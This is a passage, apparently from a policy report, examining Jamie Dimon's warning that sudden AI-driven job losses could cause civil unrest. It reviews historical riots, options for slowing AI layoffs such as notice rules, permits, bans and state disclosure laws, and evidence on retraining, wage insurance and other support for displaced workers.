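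Those experiments predate chatbots and tested the effect of reading about job losses, which is much weaker than the effect of losing a job. But they suggest that warnings like Dimon's will not cause unrest by themselves. People may also blame something other than the technology, as many did when they blamed trade for job losses that automation had helped cause.

Workers who feared for their jobs have mostly used lawful means. The Teamsters' lawsuit in California is the closest match to Dimon's example, because it involves truck drivers and the technology he described. American dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and in early 2025 ratified a contract that restricts it. Even Liz Shuler, who spoke of "a revolution" at Davos, leads a federation that works through bargaining and elections.

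Crowds have attacked AI-driven machines, but not necessarily out of anger over lost jobs. In June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles set fire to several of Waymo's driverless taxis. They were protesting against immigration raids, and the taxis were empty, expensive and easy to stop. Counting the burned taxis as evidence of anger over lost jobs would overstate that anger. Assuming that job losses played no part could understate it, since people in a crowd can have more than one grievance and few of them explain themselves to reporters.

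A calm 2026 doesn't count against Dimon's prediction, because millions of people have not lost good jobs at once.

### When job losses lead to riots

Most mass layoffs in rich countries have not caused riots, which is the main objection to Dimon's unqualified prediction, "You'll have civil unrest". Caprettini and Voth themselves write that unrest caused by technological unemployment has "so far been a rare event". They add that this calm is not inevitable, and explain that recent technologies have mostly replaced small groups of workers, such as telephone operators, fairly slowly while creating skilled jobs elsewhere.

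The job losses of April 2020 are a harder test of Dimon's prediction. Employers cut about 20 million jobs that month, at the start of the pandemic. It was the largest sudden loss of jobs in American history, and ten times the number in Dimon's example. There were riots that summer, but they followed the police killing of George Floyd. Unemployment may have made the crowds larger without being the reason they gathered.

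The comparison is unfair to Dimon in two respects. Most of the people laid off in April 2020 expected to return to their jobs, and Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, which gave many of them more than they had earned at work. The drivers in his example have no job to return to and no comparable benefits. Still, 2020 shows that a sudden, enormous loss of work need not cause unrest over jobs when people have an income and some hope of going back.

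Truck drivers have caused unrest when their incomes fell suddenly. After diesel prices soared in the 1973 oil crisis, independent drivers blocked highways. They stopped work again in early 1974, and some shot at drivers who kept working. People died, and governors in several states called out the National Guard. These drivers had lost much of their profit, but not their trucks or their work. They were a small part of the workforce, but a few hundred trucks can block a road that thousands of people need.

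That episode supports Dimon's choice of example better than his own figures do, but it also suggests a limit. The drivers of 1973 could block roads because they owned or controlled trucks, and they had leverage because the country depended on them to move goods. Drivers replaced by machines would have no trucks to block roads with and no work to withhold in a strike. Disorder is therefore perhaps more likely while driverless trucks are spreading and human drivers are still needed than after all the drivers have been replaced.

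Taken together, these cases suggest that riots over lost work become more likely when several conditions hold at once:

- The losses fall on one place or one close-knit group, even if the national total is modest.
- The work provided most of people's income, and they have little else to live on.
- There is no comparable work within reach.
- Something else goes wrong at the same time, such as a bad harvest or a jump in prices.
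- People see no lawful way to get help or to slow the change.

A sudden loss of 2 million driving jobs would meet the second condition and, for many drivers, the third. It would only partly meet the first, because truck drivers live in every state. Whether it met the last would depend on how governments responded. Unrest would then be a real possibility, and perhaps likely in some places, but the evidence supports "you could have" better than "you'll have".

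Office workers, the people Minton Beddoes had asked about, seem less likely to riot. More of them have savings, and they tend to live in or near cities with many employers, as the calmer parishes of 1830 lay near manufacturing towns. But nearby employers help only if they are hiring. The labourers who left for the towns found work because machines had not yet taken the jobs there, whereas AI could reduce hiring in accounting, customer service and software at the same time. An office worker who lost a job in one of these fields might then be unable to find work in the others, and no earlier wave of layoffs shows how a large number of educated city-dwellers in that position would behave.

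## Phasing in AI: what could be slowed, and by whom

Dimon's phase-in has some precedents abroad, since several European countries have slowed layoffs for decades, but it has almost no support in American law. The states that have passed rules on AI layoffs since 2025 have required employers to disclose the layoffs, not to delay them.

### Development, deployment and dismissals

People who want to "slow down AI" can mean at least three things:

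- Slower development: AI companies take longer to build more capable models.
- Slower deployment: employers take longer to put AI to work.
- Slower dismissals: employers use AI but take longer to let go of the people whose work it does.

Dimon's words most strongly support slower layoffs. He imagined a rule that nobody could lay off 2 million truckers "tomorrow", and in the World Economic Forum's transcript he adds, "You can phase it in over time." He only partly supported slower deployment, in that his example would also require driverless trucks to be introduced slowly. He did not support slower development, since he said of AI that "you're not gonna slow it down". Umoh combined layoffs and deployment when she wrote that he wanted to phase in the deployment of automation by slowing large job losses.

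In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause until a new federal department has written safety rules, but their bill is unlikely to pass, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). None of these proposals would stop employers from replacing staff with existing models.

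Governments can slow deployment by withholding permits, requiring a person to be present, or taxing the technology. California's legislature twice passed bills that would have required a trained human aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a federal bill that would tax AI tokens and spend the money on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. Such a tax would raise the price of automation a little, though JPMorgan Chase's token costs were so small in July 2026 that doubling them would hardly have changed its plans. Unions can also slow deployment by contract, as the American dockworkers did.

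### Advance notice

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 is the main American rule on mass layoffs. Employers with 100 or more employees must give 60 days' notice of a covered layoff, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. Broadly, the Act covers closures in which at least 50 people lose their jobs, and layoffs of at least 500 people at one site, or of at least 50 if they make up a third or more of the staff there. No official can block the layoff. An employer that gives no notice owes its workers up to 60 days' pay and benefits, so it can in effect pay them instead of giving notice.

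Advance notice of layoffs delays a wave of job losses without spreading it out. If haulage companies gave 2 million drivers 60 days' notice on the same morning, the drivers would all lose their jobs on the same day two months later, but they could look for work while still earning. If finding a job takes six months and people search as effectively while employed as they would unemployed, the notice cuts their time out of work, and so the extra unemployment, by a third.

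There is good evidence that notice helps workers. Jonas Cederlöf, Peter Fredriksson, Arash Nekoei and David Seim studied a Swedish rule that gives older workers a longer notice period. Workers with more notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs. They also probably worked less hard once they knew they were leaving, which is a cost to the employer. The benefit depends on other jobs being available, and if every haulier automates at once, few of those jobs may suit a driver.

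### Official permission and temporary bans

In the Netherlands, an employer that wants to dismiss someone for economic reasons normally needs a permit from the state's employee insurance agency. The agency checks that the reason is genuine, that the employer has chosen the right people, and that it can't move them to another suitable job. India requires government permission for layoffs at large factories, mines and plantations, though in November 2025 it raised the threshold from 100 workers to 300. France abolished a similar requirement in 1986, and Spain in 2012.

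Requiring permission for layoffs is the tool closest to what Dimon described, because an official could approve a large layoff in stages. But the Dutch system isn't designed to do that. The agency decides whether the employer still needs the work, and it accepts technological change as a reason for not needing it. A company whose software does the job of 500 clerks has an excellent case for a permit. To phase in job losses, the agency would need the power to refuse or postpone a layoff that made business sense, and a way to decide how many job losses a town could absorb each year.

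Italy went further during the pandemic, when its government banned dismissals for economic reasons in March 2020. The ban lasted until the end of June 2021 for most of industry and construction, and until the end of October for services, small firms and clothing manufacturers. It did not cover companies that closed for good or departures that unions and workers had agreed to. Meanwhile, the state paid most of the wages of employees with no work to do.

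The Bank of Italy estimated in late 2020 that the ban, the wage subsidies and the support for companies' finances had together prevented about 600,000 dismissals that year. The ban's own effect is hard to separate, because a company that can send idle staff home at public expense has little reason to dismiss them. When the ban ended, dismissals in industry rose briefly in July 2021 and then fell back, though many people had expected mass layoffs.

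Italy's experience is encouraging about how a layoff ban works in practice, but it is a much weaker guide to AI. Italy avoided a flood of layoffs when the ban ended because work came back as restaurants reopened and factories got new orders. Work that AI has taken over would still be gone when a ban expired. Italy's ban also protected permanent employees much better than temporary ones, whose employers could let their contracts run out. Temporary workers, many of them young, bore most of the country's job losses in 2020.

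### Paying employers to keep people

Under a short-time work scheme, an employer with too little work cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some employees, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. If ten clerks have only enough work for nine, each works four and a half days a week. Germany's scheme supported almost 6 million employees in April 2020. More than half of US states run a smaller version, usually called work sharing.

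The schemes save jobs. Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared Swiss employers whose applications were approved around the 2008–09 financial crisis with similar employers that officials turned down, and found that the scheme had prevented dismissals, not just postponed them. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found large positive effects on employment in Italy, but when a company's troubles were lasting, the subsidy kept people in unproductive firms and slowed the growth of better ones. Subsidizing the jobs of clerks whose work has been automated could have the same drawback, because that change is lasting by definition.

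Short-time work could still serve as a bridge while people leave of their own accord. Take a department of 1,000 people in which 8% leave each year, the rate assumed earlier for JPMorgan Chase:

| Share of jobs AI replaces | Time until departures cover the cut | Idle time to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 months | 62 years of one person's work |
| 40% | 6 years | 1,120 years of one person's work |

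The second cut is four times as large but costs eighteen times as much to cover with short-time work, because more people are idle and for longer. Short-time work is therefore a reasonable tool for gradual automation but a very expensive one for the sudden kind that worried Dimon.

Dimon preferred local incentives, such as a grant or tax credit from a city to an employer that retrains people and lays them off more slowly. The incentive works if it is worth more to the employer than the wages saved by moving faster. A city can tailor it to one employer without a national law. But the city doesn't know what the employer would have done without the money. JPMorgan Chase already intends to redeploy people and shrink mostly by attrition, so a city that paid it to do so might get nothing in return.

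Local incentives often pay companies for things they already planned to do. The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed the research on American incentives for companies to locate or expand in an area, and concluded in 2018 that they probably changed the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that received them. Incentives to delay layoffs might work better if cities offered them only after an employer had announced cuts, but then employers would have a reason to announce more cuts.

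### American laws on AI layoffs

New York, California and Connecticut have added questions about AI to the notices that employers already file. New York was first, in 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the year after New York's change. It also reports that employers nationwide blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so its proportionate share of those cuts would be around 8,500.

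Some of those cuts were too small to need a notice, and others were in other states. Even so, a count of zero is hard to believe. Executives may mention AI to investors, who tend to like it, but leave it off an official form that a union or a lawyer might read. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

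California's law is more demanding. According to a California Assembly analysis, employers there previously didn't have to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was behind the cuts. Under Senate Bill 951, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, an employer must report how many jobs it is cutting substantially because of AI or other automation, what those workers did, and what kind of system will do that work instead. The state will publish summaries every quarter. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) applies to sites with 75 or more employees that close, move, or lay off at least 50 people within 30 days. Giella gives July 2027 as the starting date, but the text doesn't include that date, and most California laws take effect on the next 1 January.

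The bill was originally closer to a phase-in. Earlier versions, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice, covered layoffs of 25 people, and barred employers from discharging affected workers during the notice period without a good reason. They would also have given workers the first chance to bid for other jobs at the company. Legislators removed all of these provisions. The law that passed leaves the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

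They also dropped a requirement that companies report when they permanently stop hiring for a job because of AI. This may be the most important omission. The best American payroll data show employers hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI rather than dismissing more of them, and layoff notices don't record that. California will instead get one official report on hiring, due by January 2028.

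California's law requires notice when a large employer lays off 50 or more people within 30 days, so one that lays off 49 every month can cut 588 jobs in a year without giving notice under that law. It would be spreading out its layoffs, as Dimon recommends, but nobody outside the company would know the reason for them.

Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on the same day. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The law concerns how an employer makes the decision, so a human manager may still dismiss a clerk because software now does her work. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills, citing the cost of compliance and possible penalties.

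In Washington, too, most proposals are about information. The research organisation GovAI examined six bills from March 2025 to March 2026 in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* and found two priorities, better data and more training. It questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. The *Great American AI Act*, which two House members released as a draft in June, would make employers estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI and describe any retraining they had offered first. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected no quick progress on it. Senator Mark Warner, who co-sponsors a compulsory reporting bill with Josh Hawley, also has a voluntary scheme before a Senate committee, according to the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026)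 describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would instead extend unemployment benefits, which cushions job losses without slowing them.

| Measure | What employers would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | State whether AI contributed | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | State whether layoffs are linked to AI | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Give details of jobs lost to AI | Signed; takes effect in 2027 |
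| California SB 947 | Have a person check automated dismissals | Signed September 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Report each year on AI's effects | Passed June 2026; unsigned in late August |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Report AI layoffs to the Labor Department | Before both houses of Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Explain AI's part in layoff notices | Discussion draft |
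| Workforce Transparency Act | Nothing compulsory | In Senate committee |

The New York act would cover businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). At the end of August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, as the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows.

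A phase-in would need layoff reporting, even though reporting doesn't slow anything by itself. Without a count, a government can't tell whether layoffs are coming faster than a region can absorb them.

### Chinese rulings

China has done more than the American states to restrict dismissals caused by AI, by interpreting an old law. Chinese employers may end a contract if a major change in objective circumstances makes it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. In December 2025 the Beijing authorities published an arbitration case about a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work and dismissed him on this ground. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI, unlike an earthquake or a change in the law, was the company's own decision, and the company couldn't pass the whole risk of that decision on to an employee.

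In 2026 a Hangzhou court reached a similar result in the case of a man whose job had been to check the output of AI models. His employer offered him another post at much lower pay and dismissed him when he refused.

The rulings matter because officials publish such cases to guide others, but they don't amount to a ban. They aren't binding precedents, and an employer that loses usually pays compensation. Employers can still retrain people, offer them reasonable alternatives or negotiate a departure. Chinese law also expressly allows mass layoffs after a major technological innovation, even though an employee dismissed individually on the wrong ground may win in court. The employer must first have tried changing the contracts, consulted the staff or their union, and reported its plan to the labour authorities.

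### Rivals will not wait

The main objection to a phase-in is Dimon's own premise that companies must use AI because their rivals will. This objection is strong against slower development or deployment, because a company that waits has a worse product, but it is weaker against slower dismissals. A bank that keeps 10,000 surplus employees for an extra year has the same software as its rivals and a higher wage bill. If each employee costs $150,000, the delay costs $1.5 billion, or about 1.4% of what JPMorgan Chase expected to spend in 2026. A bank as profitable as JPMorgan can afford this for a year or two, but a haulage company usually can't, because its margins are thin and drivers' pay is one of its largest costs.

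A national rule applies to all domestic competitors, so none is put at a disadvantage to another by following it. That is enough for work that must be done locally, such as hauling freight from Dallas to Houston, but account reconciliations can quickly be moved to another country. China is not slowing its use of AI, but its rulings make it harder to dismiss the people AI replaces. The argument that China won't wait is therefore weaker against an American limit on dismissals, which would not obviously give Chinese employers an advantage.

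### New firms, new hires and safer roads

Restrictions on layoffs wouldn't stop a new haulier from starting with driverless trucks, undercutting its older rivals and taking their customers. The older companies, still paying all their drivers, would then go bankrupt, and the drivers could be laid off, since even Italy's ban on layoffs exempted companies that closed. Limits on deployment, such as a yearly quota of permits for driverless trucks, would apply to old and new companies alike. This approach works for trucks but hardly at all for clerical work, because a government can't issue permits for every use of a language model in an office.

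Protecting current staff can also hurt people looking for work, because employers hire more cautiously when they expect dismissals to be difficult. David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab found that when American state courts began to enforce implied promises of job security, employment in those states fell by 0.8% to 1.7%. Adriana Kugler and Giovanni Pica found that both dismissals and hiring fell after a 1990 Italian reform made dismissals more costly for small firms. A short emergency ban might do less harm than these permanent rules, but it might do more if employers expected the government to extend it, as Italy's government did several times. Young people would probably lose most, and they are already the group whose prospects have worsened in occupations exposed to AI. Advance notice costs employers much less than a ban and should discourage hiring less.

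Delay also harms people outside the labour market. About 5,500 people a year die in American crashes involving large trucks. If driverless trucks would prevent a quarter of those deaths, replacing the fleet evenly over ten years instead of at once would lead to nearly 7,000 more deaths, half the number that immediate replacement would prevent over the decade. Dimon didn't weigh those deaths against the benefits of the phase-in.

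This calculation is biased in favor of the trucks, because their safety is still unproven and limited production would cause much of the delay even without a phase-in rule. But if the trucks prove safer, each further year of delay would be harder to justify, and it would be better to allow them on the road and support the drivers in some other way.

### Why a chief executive might want the rule

JPMorgan Chase has a direct interest in preventing mass unemployment, because people without wages stop paying their mortgages and credit cards. But it can do almost nothing alone. Its employees are about 0.2% of the American labour force, so if it kept them all while other companies made deep cuts, it would bear the cost and still suffer the defaults. A rule for all large employers would protect its loans. Dimon may therefore be sincere in saying the bank would accept a rule, even though it would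 never adopt the same restraint voluntarily.

A leader can also favour regulation because it hampers rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about Amodei, whose company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This suspicion fits Dimon less well, because limits on layoffs most affect companies with large staffs, and the competitors he named at Davos, such as Stripe and Revolut, have far fewer employees than his bank. Those competitors would benefit if the limits applied only to large employers.

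A simpler reason to doubt the promise is that Dimon risked little by making it. The bank would accept the rule only if that were necessary to save society, it expected to cut its workforce mainly without layoffs, and nobody who could impose such a rule was proposing one.

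## Retraining, relocation and income support for displaced workers

At Davos, Dimon called Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) a failure, and he was half right. Many of the workers who qualified for it never used it, and a study for the Labor Department found that those who did earned no more than similar workers four years later. But a later study with a better method found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years. One small part of the programme, which topped up the pay of older workers who took lower-paid jobs, seems to have cost the government nothing overall. Some evidence therefore supports Dimon's claim that a better programme is possible, though most of it comes from people who lost their jobs to imports.

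### Who qualified for TAA and what they got

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962, when the United States was opening up to trade. President Kennedy argued that people hurt by imports should not have to bear the whole cost of a policy that benefited the country. Dimon makes much the same argument about AI.

The programme covered only job losses caused by foreign competition. Until mid-2021, a clerk whose employer moved her job abroad could qualify, but a clerk whose employer replaced her with software could not. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes how a claim worked:

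1. Within a year of a layoff, at least three of the workers, their employer, their union or a state job centre sent a petition to the Labor Department.
2. An investigator in Washington checked whether imports had cut the firm's sales, whether it had moved production abroad, or whether it supplied or bought from a firm in that position. This usually took about 60 days.
3. If the department approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant over a period of about three years could claim, whoever had filed it.

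Between 1974 and 2016, petitions covered about 8.2 million workers, and the department approved about 63% of them. Once it had, the state contacted the workers and each decided what to apply for. People in full-time training could draw a weekly payment equal to their unemployment benefit, for up to 130 weeks including the ordinary benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) gives the share of participants who used some of the other benefits in the 2021 fiscal year:

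| Benefit | What it provided | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Employment services | Career advice and help with finding a job | 95% |
| Training | Course costs, typically about $7,500 a year | 51% |
| Wage insurance | Part of the lost pay, for workers aged 50 and over | 11% |
| Job-search and relocation money | Up to 90% of the costs | Under 1% |

Many eligible workers are missing from that table because they never took part. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that only about half of those eligible received a significant benefit, and Hyman cites an estimate of 25% to 45%. Some had found work quickly and didn't need help. Others ended up on disability insurance, which Hyman notes was more common than TAA among workers hurt by Chinese imports.

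The Labor Department has been unable to approve new petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance since 1 July 2022, because Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse. The House passed bills to extend it, but they didn't become law. People who lost their jobs before that date, and whose petition the department had approved, can still receive benefits. The United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) counted 995 petitions, covering 150,058 workers, that were waiting in December 2024 for investigations the law no longer allowed. The State of Connecticut's *What should I know about changes to the Trade Act of 1974?* says the department will accept no new petitions "until further notice". The programme Dimon criticised at Davos was therefore closed to newly laid-off factory workers when he spoke.

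### Two studies of whether it worked

The Labor Department's study followed people who lost their jobs mostly in 2005 and 2006. The researchers couldn't assign TAA at random because anyone who qualified had a right to it, so they compared participants in 25 states with similar people who claimed unemployment benefits but weren't eligible for TAA. They matched the two groups on age, education, previous pay, time in the job and local area.

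About 66% of the participants received some training, compared with 27% of the comparison group, and on average they spent eight times as many weeks in it. They earned much less for the first two years, as expected of people in training, but had nearly caught up by the fourth. D'Amico and Schochet calculated that to end up better off, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

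The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* used this study and three earlier ones with similar results to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

Hyman found a better comparison in the way the Labor Department handled petitions. Some investigators approved more of them than others, so two groups of workers laid off in the same industry could have different chances of getting help just because different investigators reviewed their petitions. If the choice of investigator had nothing to do with the workers' prospects, any later difference in their earnings must be due to TAA.

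He applied this method to about 300,000 workers, using Census Bureau records of their pay. Trainees gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while training. Ten years after the layoff, approved workers had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers without TAA. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from spending more time employed. But the yearly gain shrank to zero over the decade.

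The answers probably differ mainly because of who chose to take part. Someone who finds a good job within a month has no reason to start a two-year course, so the people who enrol tend to have worse prospects, in ways that age and past pay don't fully capture. D'Amico and Schochet found that participants earned $3,300 less in the fourth year than all the matched claimants, but about the same as claimants who had used up their unemployment benefit, and so had also struggled to find work. Hyman avoids the problem by comparing everyone whose petition succeeded with everyone whose petition failed, whether or not they enrolled.

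Timing also hurt TAA's results in the first study. About half of the trainees finished their courses after the 2008 recession began, while many of the comparison group had found jobs before it. Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011 and include years when the economy was stronger.

His study has limits too. It covers 24 states and the District of Columbia, leaving out Michigan and Ohio, and mostly describes stand-alone factories in rural areas. It also measures the effect of TAA only in borderline cases, where another investigator might have made a different decision. Even so, it is the better evidence on whether the help worked, and it suggests that "did not work" is too harsh a judgment of what TAA did for the people who received it.

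Whether TAA was worth the money is less clear. Hyman puts the return on the spending at between 0% and 9.1% a year and thinks the true figure is probably higher. D'Amico and Schochet concluded that the programme cost society more than it gave back, unless it had made free-trade agreements easier to pass, in which case even a modest contribution would have justified it. Dimon might make a similar argument about AI, since he wanted support for displaced workers partly to prevent unrest. A programme whose courses lose money could still be worth funding if it prevented unrest, but neither study measured that.

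### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 and over, who could take it instead of training. It paid half of the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.

Take a 55-year-old truck driver who earns the average of $59,710 and moves to a job as a forklift operator at $48,370. She has lost $11,340 a year, so the insurance pays her half of that, $5,670, until she reaches the limit:

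| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $48,370 | $48,370 | $48,370 |
| Wage insurance | $5,670 | $4,330 | $0 |
| Total | $54,040 | $52,700 | $48,370 |

The insurance covers a little under half of her loss over the first two years and nothing after that. The driver in Dimon's example, whose pay falls from $150,000 to $25,000, would use up the $10,000 in about two months.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) tests wage insurance by comparing people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before. The two groups should be almost identical except that only the older one was eligible for the insurance. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so the paper makes the same comparison among workers whose petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance had failed, and uses it to remove the effect of other rules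 that change at that age.

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. That advantage had disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 average for workers who were just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers started their first new job about three months earlier. The government more than recovered the cost because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more in tax.

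Hyman and colleagues found no sign that workers eligible for wage insurance settled for lower pay, although critics worry that it subsidises bad jobs. They also found no sign that eligible workers were more likely to move into a growing industry, as some supporters had hoped.

People just under 50 could still get training and extended unemployment benefit, so the study shows the effect of adding wage insurance to those benefits. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on earnings and employment. That would still favour wage insurance, because it costs less and doesn't require two years of classes.

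Trials in other countries were less successful. In a five-city experiment, Canada paid 75% of lost wages, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. In Germany, few people used a similar scheme, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job. Both results suggest keeping the rules simple.

Wage insurance may not work as well after the sudden job losses Dimon had in mind. If AI displaced 100,000 people a month and wage insurance cut their search from six months to three, the extra unemployment would fall from 600,000 to 300,000. But that assumes there are enough vacancies. Otherwise, insured workers would find jobs sooner only by making others wait longer. Hyman and colleagues don't account for this when they claim that the scheme pays for itself.

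### Retraining for which job?

The main difficulty in retraining people displaced by AI is finding them a job that AI won't soon change too. It is easy to choose badly. According to Hyman, TAA trainees between 2001 and 2007 most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. Software now transcribes speech for almost nothing, and clerical jobs are among the most exposed to AI.

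D'Amico and Schochet found that, of those who took occupational training and had a job in the fourth year, only 37% were working in the occupation they had trained for. Hyman suspects that the gains from TAA faded because the skills went out of date, which would be a bad sign for retraining now. If the length of software task that AI can complete keeps growing tenfold a year, it will grow a hundredfold during a two-year course. Jobs don't disappear at that rate, but a college would find it hard to promise students that a particular office job will still exist when they graduate.

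The best evidence on workers exposed to AI is more encouraging. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Benjamin Hyman, Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph studied 1.6 million spells of training under the main federal job-training law between 2012 and 2023. They compared trainees from occupations exposed to AI with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the exposed workers' earnings substantially, though by about 25% less than it did for workers from less exposed occupations. Exposed workers who trained for work that uses a lot of AI gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. Advising a displaced clerk to learn to use AI may therefore be a mistake, even if the advice suits people who still have jobs.

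Most of those gains came in the latest years of the data, when employers badly needed staff. Hiring had stalled by November 2026, so the same courses might help less now. The trainees also lost their jobs in ordinary times, before language models could have displaced many workers.

Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026) combined occupations' exposure to AI with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets to estimate who would cope worst with displacement. They found that most American workers in highly exposed occupations were fairly well placed to adapt. About 6 million were not, and most of those were women in clerical and administrative jobs. Support aimed at this group would be much cheaper than support for everyone whose job AI might change.

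Involving employers before a course starts can reduce the risk of training people for the wrong job. In what economists call sectoral training, programmes prepare people for particular jobs in one industry, such as health care or information technology, with help from firms that are hiring. Lawrence Katz and his co-authors reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings by at least a tenth, and in the best cases by a third or more. But the programmes screened applicants carefully and mostly served low-paid workers rather than people who had lost a long-held job. Some of the most successful courses also led to jobs in computer support, which AI may now be changing.

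Governments could instead steer people towards work that needs someone physically present, such as nursing care or electrical repair. Two of the five occupations on the TAA list were like this, and they have held up better than the other three. But nursing aides earn far less than most truck drivers, and if many displaced people trained for the same few occupations, wages in those occupations would probably fall.

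Longer courses may help as well, since Hyman found that the gains from TAA faded only in states where training was short. But the pace of AI seems to favour short courses that people can repeat. Longer courses are perhaps safer if they teach general skills, and shorter ones if they prepare people for existing vacancies.

With wage insurance, officials don't have to predict which occupations will survive. Workers take the best job they can find and can move again if AI changes that job too.

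### Moving away and retiring early

Dimon also wanted to help people relocate. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program paid up to 90% of the cost of moving for a new job, yet relocation and job-search money made up less than 0.1% of its spending. The removal van is often the smallest cost of a move, because people also have to sell a house in a town that has just lost its main employer, and a spouse may have to give up a job.

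Still, Hyman found that in areas with high unemployment, workers with TAA were about 20 percentage points more likely than comparable workers to move to a different local labour market, and about 28 points more likely to change industry. Training seems to have given them a reason to move. In Germany, Marco Caliendo, Steffen Künn and Robert Mahlstedt found that unemployed people who moved with a relocation subsidy got better-paid and more stable jobs, largely because they had searched over a wider area.

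Relocation works when jobs are scarce in one place and plentiful in another, such as after a town loses a factory. It would help truck drivers in Texas if driverless trucks arrived there years before they reached Ohio, but it would do little for a payments clerk if banks everywhere were automating the same work.

Dimon also listed early retirement, but Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) had no real benefit of this kind. The closest it came was letting people nearing retirement draw income support without training, under a rule Congress dropped in 2011. Disability insurance has often served as unofficial early retirement.

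Early retirement suits a 62-year-old driver better than a two-year course, because she would have little time left to use the new skills. In the Labor Department's study, older participants were still behind their comparison group after four years, while younger ones had caught up. But retiring someone early on $30,000 a year from 60 to 65 costs $150,000, which is 15 times the maximum payment from TAA's wage insurance. Early retirement may also harm some of the people who accept it. When Austria made it easier for older workers in certain regions to leave work early, Andreas Kuhn and his co-authors found that men who did so died somewhat younger, but women did not.

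### Doubling the earned income tax credit

Dimon made his $60 billion proposal to double the earned income tax credit while talking about low earners, not AI, so it would be wrong to call it his plan for displaced workers.

In 2026 the credit gives a parent of two 40 cents for each dollar earned, up to $7,316. As earnings rise further, the credit stays level and then shrinks to zero. Anyone whose credit is larger than their tax bill receives the difference in cash. Workers without children get at most $664, and nothing once they earn about $20,000.

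A parent of two who earns $14,000 now gets $5,600, so doubling the credit would bring the payment close to the $12,000 Dimon had in mind. A childless worker on the same income gets about $420. Dimon's cost estimate looks too low because he wanted to include childless workers in full. Doubling the existing credit, which costs a little over $60 billion a year, would use up his whole budget, and every million childless workers who received $12,000 would add nearly $12 billion.

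Dimon expected a larger credit to draw people into work. The research organisation MDRC tested a smaller version of this, offering low-paid adults without dependent children up to $2,000 a year. Employment rose slightly in New York and not at all in Atlanta. A much larger credit might have a larger effect, but these results aren't evidence that it would pay for itself.

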